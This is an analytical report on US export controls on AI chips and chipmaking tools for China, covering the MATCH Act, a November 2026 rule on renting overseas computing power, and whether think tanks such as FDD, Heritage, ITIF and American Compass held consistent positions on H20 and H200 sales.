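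ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that US rules forbid American toolmakers from doing this work at advanced Chinese plants, while Dutch and Japanese rules allow it. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk expect the machines to stop working within a year if this servicing stopped. IO+ reports that the share of usable chips would fall within 12 to 18 months. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement of the bill, says Huawei's existing machines could become obsolete "within a few years".

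ChinaTalk doubts that a servicing ban would stop the factories. Most of the engineers who service the machines in China are Chinese, and the factories could hire them directly at higher pay. Parts are a bigger problem. The lasers in a DUV machine wear out, and the usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. RSLaser, a Beijing company, might replace those suppliers, and unauthorised copies of parts are common in the industry. A ban that didn't cover spare lasers would probably achieve little.

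### Negotiate first, then extend US law

Republican Pete Ricketts and Democrat Andy Kim led the Senate version of the MATCH Act, and Republican Michael Baumgartner led the House version. As introduced in April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) gives officials 60 days to list the machines that China and other countries of concern can't make in high volume at comparable quality. The list must include every DUV immersion machine and the tools that cut and fill the vertical connections in stacked memory. Officials must also list the Chinese plants that make advanced chips and every plant owned by Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong and the two memory makers. Existing foreign-owned factories in China are exempt.

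American diplomats would then ask the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries to adopt matching controls. If a country missed the deadline, Commerce would have to apply US controls to exports by that country's companies. The bill covers any foreign machine that contains controlled American content, or even a chip presumably made with American technology. BIS already claims this kind of authority over foreign-made tools, but McGuire (2025) told the House subcommittee that key allies are exempt from it. He recommended suspending the exemptions until allied rules fully matched American ones, which is close to what the bill would do.

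The House Foreign Affairs Committee worked from a milder text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| | Bill as introduced | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match US controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Policy allies should apply to exports to listed plants | Denial | Presumption of denial |
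| US rule on servicing at those plants | Licence required, policy of denial | Licence required |

If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the first version would give allies until late May 2027, or late August with an extension. The second would give them until late August, or late October with an extension. China could keep buying machines in the meantime, a risk acknowledged in both texts.

Zhang (2026) reported in late November, in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, that the Senate text kept the policy of denying servicing licences. A week later, Eastland reported that the version for the defence package no longer banned servicing outright but would require companies such as ASML to get US permission.

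The value of that concession depends on how Commerce would judge the applications. The House substitute also replaced the ban with a licence requirement, but it made officials certify that they would judge servicing by "the same standard" as exports to the plants, and that standard was a presumption of denial. ASML would therefore have gained very little. If Commerce instead reviewed applications case by case, the administration could let Dutch engineers keep working in Chinese factories for as long as it liked, and could use their licences to bargain with Beijing. Congress had not published the final wording by 4 December.

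ChinaTalk says the bill would make tool controls almost immutable, since no president could lift them alone. That is too strong if the final bill keeps a clause, found in both House texts, that would end the act after five years.

### Did tools hold the coalition together?

*Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), the sponsors' announcement from Senator Pete Ricketts' office, includes endorsements from the Institute for Progress, American Compass and FDD Action. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised the bill for giving allies a simple choice between matching American controls and having the US government close the gaps itself. Analysts at the American Enterprise Institute and the Council on Foreign Relations also praised it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed it in July along with the other two chip bills.

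But nearly all of these supporters had also opposed chip sales to China. Hammond signed the H20 letter, and ARI, American Compass and FDD Action backed the AI Overwatch Act. Their agreement on tools therefore doesn't show that the issue attracted new supporters. A better test is what people who favoured chip sales said about tools.

David Sacks supported limits on at least some chipmaking tools while defending some chip sales to China. In May 2025 he called the limit on EUV machines the "single most important export control" in semiconductors, according to Reuters. Two months later he defended H20 sales as a way to take customers from Huawei, while saying the US shouldn't sell China its best chips, according to Lowe (2025), in *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*. These positions are consistent, because Huawei can't replace Nvidia if it can't get the machines. Ball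 testified that Sacks had also recognised the threat from DUV machines, but that secondhand account doesn't show that Sacks endorsed the MATCH Act. Representative Rich McCormick is a clearer case, because he voted against the AI Overwatch Act in committee but was an original cosponsor of the MATCH Act.

The administration as a whole didn't follow the same logic. If its guiding aim had been to keep China dependent on US chips, it would have tightened the limits on tools as it loosened those on chips. In Export Compliance Daily's *US Seems Hesitant to Control Chip Equipment to Avoid Hurting China Talks* (2025), the researcher Sam Winter-Levy said some officials had accepted that China should stay dependent on H20s, but he also saw the government holding back on new tool controls because it wanted a trade deal and feared that Beijing would cut off rare earths. When the MATCH Act appeared, BIS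 had made no substantive change to its tool controls since December 2024.

ITIF's position on tools is less clear. In *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025), ITIF counts limits on equipment among the "increasingly stringent" controls of the Biden years and calls for a clear, consistent and bipartisan strategy. The paper appeared four months before the MATCH Act, so it doesn't show ITIF's view of the bill. But ITIF's general argument is a problem for anyone who wants to sell chips and withhold tools. If cutting off Nvidia's chips gave Huawei customers, cutting off foreign machines should also give Chinese toolmakers customers.

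That objection is convincing for some machines but weak for others. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the level needed for advanced chips, so a ban could quickly bring Chinese toolmakers more business. China is much further behind in lithography. Its best-known immersion machine hasn't been confirmed in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. CNAS adds that selling and servicing foreign equipment helps China build its own industry, because Chinese engineers learn from it.

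Lawmakers were less united on tools than the endorsements suggest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the substitute by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to BillTrack50. The other two chip bills had drawn only two opposing votes combined in the same committee. The tools bill united some people who disagreed about chips, but it also drew opposition of its own, perhaps because it puts pressure on allies and covers a whole industry instead of mainly one company.

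### What ASML and the allies say

According to Zhang, Dutch Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters during a visit to Beijing in November, "Our focus is on making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed." His ministry calls the bill's reach over foreign companies "unacceptable" and wants to keep judging exports case by case under Dutch law. The Netherlands accepts controls in principle, and it has blocked EUV sales and joined the United States and Japan in a 2023 agreement on equipment.

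ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued that the bill would accelerate China's development of competing technology. He put the cost of a full servicing ban at 14% to 15% of ASML's revenue, according to IO+. That estimate must include lost machine sales as well as lost servicing income, because IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts service revenue from China at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, at most about 4% of the company's 2025 revenue. ASML already expected China's share of its sales to fall from 29% in 2025 to about 20% in 2026.

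ASML could also break one country's law by obeying another's. Under decrees China adopted in 2026, foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. John Moolenaar answered that ASML will lose the market anyway, because Beijing will use the machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out. He may be right about Beijing's intentions, but ASML may still prefer to keep selling there until that happens.

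The allies' best argument is that Washington is asking Dutch and Japanese companies to give up Chinese revenue while American firms remain free to sell China some advanced chips. CNAS, which supports the bill, concedes this and says the United States should tighten its chip controls too if it wants real cooperation. The argument is awkward for Sacks's position. Selling chips while withholding tools may be a consistent strategy towards China, but the Dutch would bear much of the cost while Nvidia collected the revenue.

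Equal treatment would help American toolmakers, because their foreign competitors could no longer service machines that American companies are barred from servicing. But the American companies would also lose business, because the bill restricts sales to plants they can still supply. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) reported in April that industry had raised concerns about limits on tools, and said the White House was likely to object too.

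### Why renting was legal, or seemed to be

Export controls apply when somebody ships a product or transfers software or technology, but a Chinese developer that rents a chip in Malaysia receives only the results of the chip's calculations. BIS had advised for years that selling computing capacity was not subject to its rules, because the provider wasn't sending the user any controlled item, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

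The October 2023 rule barred unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. It left unclear whether chips that a Malaysian company owned and rented to ByteDance were "for" ByteDance. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance was already a top customer of Oracle and Google. He added that Malaysia had gained about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

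In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to data centres that train models for Chinese companies was a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A red flag requires the seller to look into the sale but doesn't forbid ordinary commercial renting.

Congress tried to settle the question with the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the use of restricted technology over the internet. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, after a 51 to 0 committee vote, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The next day, BIS announced its policy allowing H200 sales. An earlier version of the bill had passed the House in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. The new version had not become law by late 2026.

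### The November 2026 rule

BIS then acted without the new law. Its interim rule, released on 16 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The total covers all such customers together, and it includes separate data centres that share work. In hardware terms:

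12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips are enough to reach the limit. At 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations at which the AI diffusion rule began to control a model. A limit this low covers everyday inference and small experiments as well as frontier training.

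A seller must find out who its customer's customers are. If a data centre can't or won't say, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt first. Data centres that were already renting to Chinese companies have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule isn't a ban. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products, as long as the operator or supplier files with BIS. This exemption should help ByteDance.

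The rule applies only to data centres outside the United States. A Chinese company could still rent the same chips in Texas, because nobody has exported them.

The legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority, and then claimed much of that authority without the Act. BIS also now reads the 2023 rule as having covered some renting all along, so that a licence was already required if a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. On this reading, companies that went without one should report themselves. National Law Review is openly sarcastic about this retroactive reading. A data-centre operator that relied on the earlier advice would have reason to complain.

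### Who wanted to restrict renting?

The most visible support came from inside government. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it. Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, backed the cloud provisions in the AI Overwatch Act. A revised November draft of that bill would permanently ban remote access to the most advanced chips, according to Lau and colleagues. That is stricter than the Commerce rule's case-by-case licences, and a statute would give the restriction a firmer legal basis. Eastland describes the provisions as aimed at overseas data centres, so the gap for American ones may remain.

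In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for action against Chinese use of foreign data centres. His reason applies equally to hawks and safety advocates, because a model trained on rented chips is as capable as one trained on chips its developer owns.

Caixin reported that cloud companies expected higher compliance costs from the House bill and that stricter identity checks raised privacy concerns. The more principled opposition, including *The Jensen Huang Panic*, accepts the market-access argument. That argument is stronger for rented computing than for chip sales, because a renter depends on American hardware month by month and Washington can order the supplier to stop.

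A hawk can accept all of that and still object to renting, because a customer who is later cut off keeps the models it has already trained. Renting therefore brings back the disagreement over chip sales that tool controls had partly avoided. A threshold as low as 758 H100s is also hard to reconcile with the targeted enforcement that Castro of ITIF prefers.

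## Which organisations held their position?

An organisation held its position if its published view on chip sales to China stayed the same through three events: the Trump administration's approval of H20 sales in July 2025, its approval of H200 sales that December, and the fight in Congress over the AI Overwatch Act. Both consistent supporters and consistent opponents of the sales meet this definition.

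The H200 decision was the hardest test for conservatives, because objecting meant contradicting a Republican president about a chip he had personally approved. Support for the AI Overwatch Act is weaker evidence of where a group stood. In Khawam's account, the H200 falls in the bill's lower tier, which Commerce could still license for China after notifying Congress. A group could therefore back the bill and accept some H200 sales, or oppose the sales but dislike the bill because it didn't want Congress voting on licences.

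The AI diffusion rule needs separate treatment because it limited sales to countries such as Poland and India. A group could oppose it and still want to ban sales to China.

A report published in an organisation's name commits it most, a fellow's article commits it less, and a signature on someone else's letter commits it least.

### Conservatives who opposed the sales

American Compass has the fullest record. Its chief economist, Oren Cass, signed the July 2025 letter against H20 sales. A few months later, American Compass's *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* recommended banning all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It also proposed location checks on chips and giving allies a chance to adopt their own controls before Washington extended US law to their companies. The MATCH Act took much the same approach the following spring.

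On 14 January 2026 Cass told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the administration had "inexplicably reversed course" by preparing to license the H200. American Compass had already endorsed the AI Overwatch Act, which is milder than its own proposal, but there is no sign that it stopped wanting a full ban.

American Compass is a poor guide to what free-market conservatives think, since Cass founded it to argue against them. Its paper lists solar panels, electric vehicles, telecommunications and rare earths as industries the United States lost by trading with China. Because American Compass regrets that trade too, it can support chip controls without making an exception to its views on trade.

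The Heritage Foundation, which defends private enterprise, is a better test. In its 2023 paper on a "New Cold War" with China, it called for limits on Chinese access to technology with military uses. In *Don't Feed the Beast*, an article for The Daily Signal, Heritage's Jeff Smith (2025) called the proposed H200 sales "a colossal mistake". He still hoped to influence the decision, but the article appeared on 8 December, the day Donald Trump announced it. Smith argued, as he and Bryan Burack had in October, that it made little sense to strengthen China's AI industry, which was short of computing power, while American companies wanted more chips.

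Heritage Action, Heritage's lobbying partner, supports all three chip bills. Its page *Stop Giving China Our Chips!* urges readers to contact Congress about them. The page is imprecise about the technology, claiming that "the same AI chips used in our phones" are helping America's adversaries. The bills mainly cover data-centre processors, which are not used in phones.

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) signed the July 2025 letter and then another on 27 August 2026 with Chris Griswold of American Compass and Steve Chartan of Heritage Action. FAI's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026) reproduces the second letter, which asked House Republican leaders to keep the three bills in the defence package. The signatories complained that legal chip sales to China were worsening shortages for American and allied users, a complaint that covers the H200 without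 naming it. Hammond signed as FAI's AI policy director and the foundation posted the letter among its public filings, so this letter is better evidence of FAI's own position than his earlier signature.

Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute and David Feith also signed the July 2025 letter. Feith signed as a former official and later became a senior fellow at Hudson. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that the administration had "moved in the right direction" by blocking the H20, but he criticised both later approvals and asked senators to pass the AI Overwatch Act. He responded to the free-market objection by arguing that light regulation at home had never required selling sensitive technology to hostile powers.

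Two people from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) signed the July letter. Its lobbying arm, FDD Action, endorsed the House version of the AI Overwatch Act in January 2026, and the Senate version on the day senators introduced it (FDD Action, 2026). In July, after the head of BIS confirmed that a few H200s had reached China, FDD published Jack Burnham's policy brief *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026). Burnham argued that Beijing had let companies buy the chips to relieve a shortage while it prepared Chinese replacements, and could change its mind later. On that view, the sales give China time to develop its own chips rather than making it dependent on American ones.

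The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) has no institutional position. AEI scholar Derek Scissors rejected the dependence argument on 16 November 2026. A week later, Scissors and Wong (2026) criticised Washington in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* for "aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit". Both pieces appeared after the Nvidia scandal had made that position easier to take, so they are weak evidence of where AEI's scholars stood on the H20.

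### Free-market groups on the other side

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) held its position as consistently as the hawks did. It had objected to broad chip controls before the H20 approval. Ten days after Trump announced the H200 sales, ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) supported them but criticised the government's 25% charge. ITIF wanted officials to press Beijing for market access in trade talks instead of taking a share of the money. It also said the H20 ban had been "achieving exactly what China wanted".

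ITIF's Daniel Castro opposed the AI Overwatch Act in November 2026. He argued that giving Congress a chance to block licences would create political uncertainty even about sales that met all existing rules.

Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group unconnected to the America First Policy Institute, also opposed the bill. *Say no to veto* (2026), by its analyst Mario Ottero in the Washington Examiner, accepts that adversaries shouldn't get America's latest technology but objects to a congressional veto. Ottero's main evidence is that leading American chipmakers earn about two-thirds of their revenue abroad and need it to pay for research. Most of that revenue isn't at stake, because the veto would apply to sales to China and a few other countries, and the same bill would make it easier for American companies to install chips elsewhere. Licensed sales to China brought in about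 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in their best quarter.

The Abundance Institute is harder to classify. Neil Chilson, who has worked on AI policy there, wrote an op-ed in May 2026 headlined "AI Overwatch Act Would Help China". Sobolik replied in the *Wall Street Journal* with *We Should Starve Adversaries of AI Compute*. Chilson's own view is clear from the headline, but an op-ed isn't a statement by the institute.

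### The safety-oriented groups

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked for limits on the H20 in April 2025 and organised the July letter. It endorsed the AI Overwatch Act when Brian Mast introduced it, 11 days after Trump's H200 announcement. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's press release, ARI's president, Brad Carson, called AI chips "strategic technologies with national security implications, not ordinary exports". He evidently had the H200 in mind, but the bill would allow some H200 sales, so his endorsement can't be counted as a statement against them.

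The Institute for Progress (IFP) published the most detailed case against the H20 and still wanted tighter chip controls in 2026. It has also supplied many of the figures other groups use. The July letter and American Compass both cited its H20 paper, and Feith relied on its estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million from American companies. These groups' agreement about how far behind China is therefore partly reflects their shared use of IFP's work.

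Anthropic welcomed the H20 ban, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, attacked the H200 sales. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) criticised the H200 policy soon after BIS published it.

### The record

In the H20 column, "letter" means the letter of 28 July 2025 that Americans for Responsible Innovation published. "No statement found" means that a search found no statement. "Not researched" means that no search was done, so a statement may well exist.

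| Organisation | H20 sales | H200 sales | AI Overwatch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDD | Against: Montgomery and Singleton signed the letter | Against, 16 July 2026 (FDD) | For, 21 January 2026 (FDD Action) |
| Hudson Institute | Against: Sobolik signed the letter | Against, 11 June 2026 (Feith) | For, 11 June 2026 (Feith) |
| AEI | No statement found | Rejected the dependence argument, 16 November 2026 (Scissors) | Urged Congress to act, 23 November 2026 (Scissors and Wong) |
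| Heritage Foundation | Against chip sales in general, October 2025 (The Daily Signal) | Against, 8 December 2025 (Smith) | For, 27 August 2026, through Heritage Action (Foundation for American Innovation) |
| American Compass | Against: Cass signed the letter | Against, 14 January 2026 (Cass) | For, 19 December 2025 (House Foreign Affairs Committee) |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Against: Hammond signed the letter | Against legal chip sales in general, 27 August 2026 (Foundation for American Innovation) | For, 27 August 2026 (Foundation for American Innovation) |
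| America First Policy Institute | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |
| ITIF | Critical of the ban, 18 December 2025 (ITIF), but Brown signed the letter | For, 18 December 2025 (ITIF) | Against, 12 November 2026 (Castro) |
| Cato Institute | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |
| R Street Institute | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |
| Mercatus Center | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |
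| Abundance Institute | No statement found | No statement found | No institutional statement found; Chilson against, 27 May 2026 (Sobolik) |
| ARI | Against, 11 April 2025, and Carson signed the letter | No separate statement found | For, 19 December 2025 (House Foreign Affairs Committee) |
| Institute for Progress | Against, 15 April 2025, and Fist signed the letter | No statement found | No statement found |
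| IAPS | Not researched | Against, January 2026 | Not researched |
| Encode | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |
| Future of Life Institute | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |
| Anthropic | For the ban, 30 April 2025 | Against, 2026 (Amodei) | Not researched |

Six organisations have a recorded position on every decision, and none is known to have reversed itself. FDD, Hudson, Heritage, American Compass and FAI opposed the sales throughout, and ITIF favoured them throughout.

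Heritage and American Compass spoke out before the H200 announcement or within weeks of it, when an objection might still have changed the policy. The Hudson and FAI statements in the table came six and eight months after the announcement, so they show what those two organisations thought by the summer of 2026, but not whether they were willing to say so in December.

The table omits Cato, R Street and Mercatus, the groups one would most expect to defend free trade in chips, so it may make the market-oriented side look more hawkish than it is.

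### Where they stood on the diffusion rule

FDD and Hudson both criticised the diffusion rule but opposed chip sales to China. In May 2025 FDD called the rule too rigid, but thought it would probably have made "significant progress" in keeping leading AI technology from Beijing. Feith said in 2026 that the administration had stopped enforcing it "for some good reasons". He and Burnham complained that dropping it without a replacement had apparently let Chinese companies buy advanced chips without a licence. Burnham wrote that the Commerce Department had "belatedly acknowledged" this in May 2026.

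ITIF opposed the rule in January 2025. Anthropic wanted to keep it with changes, and ARI regretted its repeal. I have not found statements on the rule from Heritage, American Compass or FAI.

Counting the diffusion rule as part of the test would make Hudson seem to have wavered. It would also group FDD with ITIF, because both opposed the rule, and hide their disagreement over almost every chip sale that followed.

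### One ITIF name on the H20 letter

The July 2025 letter lists Michael A. Brown next to ITIF's name. Less than five months later, ITIF wrote that critics of the H200 sales were "wrong for a number of reasons".

Brown may have disagreed with his colleagues, and the letter may have listed affiliations only to identify the signatories, not to commit their employers. Everything ITIF published in its own name, before and after the letter, favoured sales. It therefore makes sense to count ITIF as a consistent supporter of sales and Brown as a dissenter.

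By the same standard, Sobolik's signature didn't commit Hudson, and Hammond's didn't commit FAI. Both organisations count as opponents of the H20 sales mainly because their later statements, unlike ITIF's, agree with what their staff had signed. IFP had published its own paper against the H20 three months before Tim Fist signed, so its position doesn't depend on his signature.

### Why nobody seems to have changed their mind

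None of the analysts named above is known to have switched sides, though many events between July 2025 and December 2026 might have changed their minds, including Beijing's refusal of chips that Chinese companies wanted.

But people on each side could fit these events to what they already believed. After Washington allowed the H20, Beijing told companies not to buy it. ITIF concluded that China had been happy with the American ban all along. ITIF could as easily have concluded that selling chips to China wouldn't keep it dependent, because Beijing wouldn't let companies buy them.

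Feith also had to explain why China had received no H200s by April 2026. He suggested that some officials in Beijing wanted to force Chinese labs to use Huawei's chips, while others were holding out for Blackwells or already getting better chips by smuggling and renting. When Beijing then let some H200s in, Burnham took it as a sign of how badly China needed them. The hawks thus counted the purchases as support for their case without counting the earlier refusal against it.

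Consistency of this kind isn't much of a recommendation. Smith did better by saying what would make him reconsider. He wrote that the United States would have to re-evaluate and update its controls if China could make competitive substitutes "at comparable scale and reliability". On the IFP figures, Huawei's 2026 output would be 0.9% to 2.3% of the American total, so that condition was far from met. Neither Feith nor Cass offered Congress a comparable test.

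American Compass and FDD changed what they asked for but not their overall direction. American Compass first supported a complete ban, then a bill that permits some sales. FDD first asked for a more flexible replacement for the diffusion rule, and by July 2026 it was also asking Congress for tighter controls on Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment.

### Party loyalty

Heritage and ITIF held their positions under both Biden and Trump. Trump blocked the H20 in April 2025, allowed it in July, and later allowed the much stronger H200. Heritage had wanted controls under Joe Biden and still wanted them under Trump, which suggests it wasn't following its party. ITIF opposed Biden's diffusion rule, criticised Trump's 25% charge, and then opposed a Republican bill to restrain Trump's chip sales.

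The August 2026 letter is the clearest evidence against the loyalty explanation. On the day it came out, Chalfant (2026) reported in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* that the White House and the technology industry opposed the three bills. American Compass, FAI and Heritage Action were therefore asking Republican leaders in the House to defy a Republican president.

Loyalty had more influence on how they worded their objections. They could oppose the president's policy by appealing to his earlier commitments. Cass opened his January testimony with a statement about denying AI chips to foreign adversaries, then admitted he had copied it from Trump's AI Action Plan. Smith's article and the August letter quote the same passage. Cass blamed business executives for the change of policy, and Smith ended by saying he trusted Trump to "make the right decision".

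Critics of the AI Overwatch Act treated it as a question of loyalty to Trump. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) quotes the activist Laura Loomer complaining that the bill "yanks control of advanced AI chip exports away from President Trump". This argument seems to have worked better on wavering politicians than on think tanks.

Supporting the three bills became less risky in November 2026. By then, according to The Korea Times, administration officials were giving Congress technical feedback on the MATCH Act, although the White House still hadn't endorsed any of the bills.

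### Access to people in power

The supporters of controls had plenty of access to Congress. FDD Action, American Compass and ARI all appeared in Mast's announcement of the AI Overwatch Act, and Cass testified to Mast's committee a month later. Mast also discussed the chip controls at a Hudson event, according to a June article posted by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026). Feith was the National Security Council's senior director for technology before joining Hudson.

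Probably none of this caused their positions. Committee chairmen tend to invite witnesses who will support their bills, so Cass probably got the invitation because of his views. Feith's time in government may have shaped his views, but he criticised the administration even though doing so risked annoying former colleagues.

Heritage Action and FAI don't appear to have softened their public statements to protect their access to the White House, though outsiders can't tell whether they held anything back. The America First Policy Institute would be the best group to check for this, since veterans of the first Trump administration founded it.

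Nvidia had the most valuable access. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes Trump as a close ally of Jensen Huang who helped bring him back as chief executive. That relationship helps explain why the government approved the sales, but does little to explain which think tanks agreed.

### Money

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, has argued that wealthy donors manufactured public distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces his claim to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped groups concerned with AI risk. Weiss-Blatt says that donors linked to effective altruism have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI, and that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was by far the largest of them.

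Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it sees enormous potential benefits in AI and backs "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on its risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, called the network "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics claim. He also pointed out that most people who dislike AI worry about jobs, cheating and bias, which aren't the donors' main concerns.

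Even if the $1 billion figure is right, it covers work on AI risk in general, and Sacks was talking about public opinion. We can't tell from the figure or his remarks who paid for advocacy on chip exports.

Roytburg links only one organisation in the table to Open Philanthropy money. She writes, without giving amounts, that Open Philanthropy has funded alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended) at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman was talking about "winning diffusion" just after Anthropic had asked to keep the diffusion rule. This difference suggests that the money didn't decide the two companies' positions on chip policy, but it is one comparison on one rule, and both companies had commercial reasons for what they said.

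The research for this report did not cover disclosed grants to the other organisations from Open Philanthropy, Nvidia or other technology companies. ITIF says corporations are among its supporters, but the note attached to Castro's work doesn't name them. For nearly every organisation in the table, it is therefore untested whether donors explain its position.

A full list of grants wouldn't show whether money changes minds either. Donors look for groups that already agree with them, so one would expect Open Philanthropy to fund supporters of controls and Nvidia to fund opponents in any case. A group that changed its position soon after a large grant, or kept it after a funder objected, would be better evidence. No organisation in the table is known to have changed position. Money could still affect which groups can afford to hire staff and lobby.

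### Mission

An organisation's purpose predicts its position better than party affiliation does. FDD, American Compass and ITIF all responded to the H200 in line with commitments they already had. FDD works on national security, and it treated the chips as military goods. American Compass thinks trade with China has hollowed out American industry, and it saw the H200 sale as another example. ITIF wants American technology companies to beat foreign ones and reinvest the profits, so it wanted Nvidia to have the Chinese market.

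The safety-oriented groups' mission explains their interest in chips but not the arguments they used. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter to Senate leaders that Encode and the Future of Life Institute also signed. The signatories describe "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity" and ask for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. The letter doesn't mention chips or China. By contrast, when ARI endorsed the chip bills in July, Rocco quoted Carson on the danger of losing America's lead. None of the five conservative organisations that opposed chip sales throughout signed the September letter.

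A preference for free markets predicts very little about an organisation's position on export controls. Heritage and FAI are on one side, and ITIF and Americans for Prosperity are on the other. Fear of China isn't enough to explain the split either, because ITIF also wants to slow China's technological rise. ITIF and the hawks disagree about whether selling chips helps or hurts that goal, and they start from different facts.

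Cass writes in *Trump’s reversal on AI chips is a historic blunder* that since October 2022 the American share of the world's AI computing power has risen from 51% to 74%, while China's has fallen from 33% to 14%. ITIF puts the American share of computing capacity at 44% and China's at about a quarter, and says China has more than it can use. The American share is more than five times China's in Cass's figures and less than twice China's in ITIF's. ITIF seems to be counting all data centres and Cass only AI computing, which would explain some of the difference. Anyone who accepts Cass's figures will think the controls are working and that selling the H200 would undo them, while anyone who accepts ITIF's will think China hardly needs the chips and Nvidia may as well earn the revenue from selling them.
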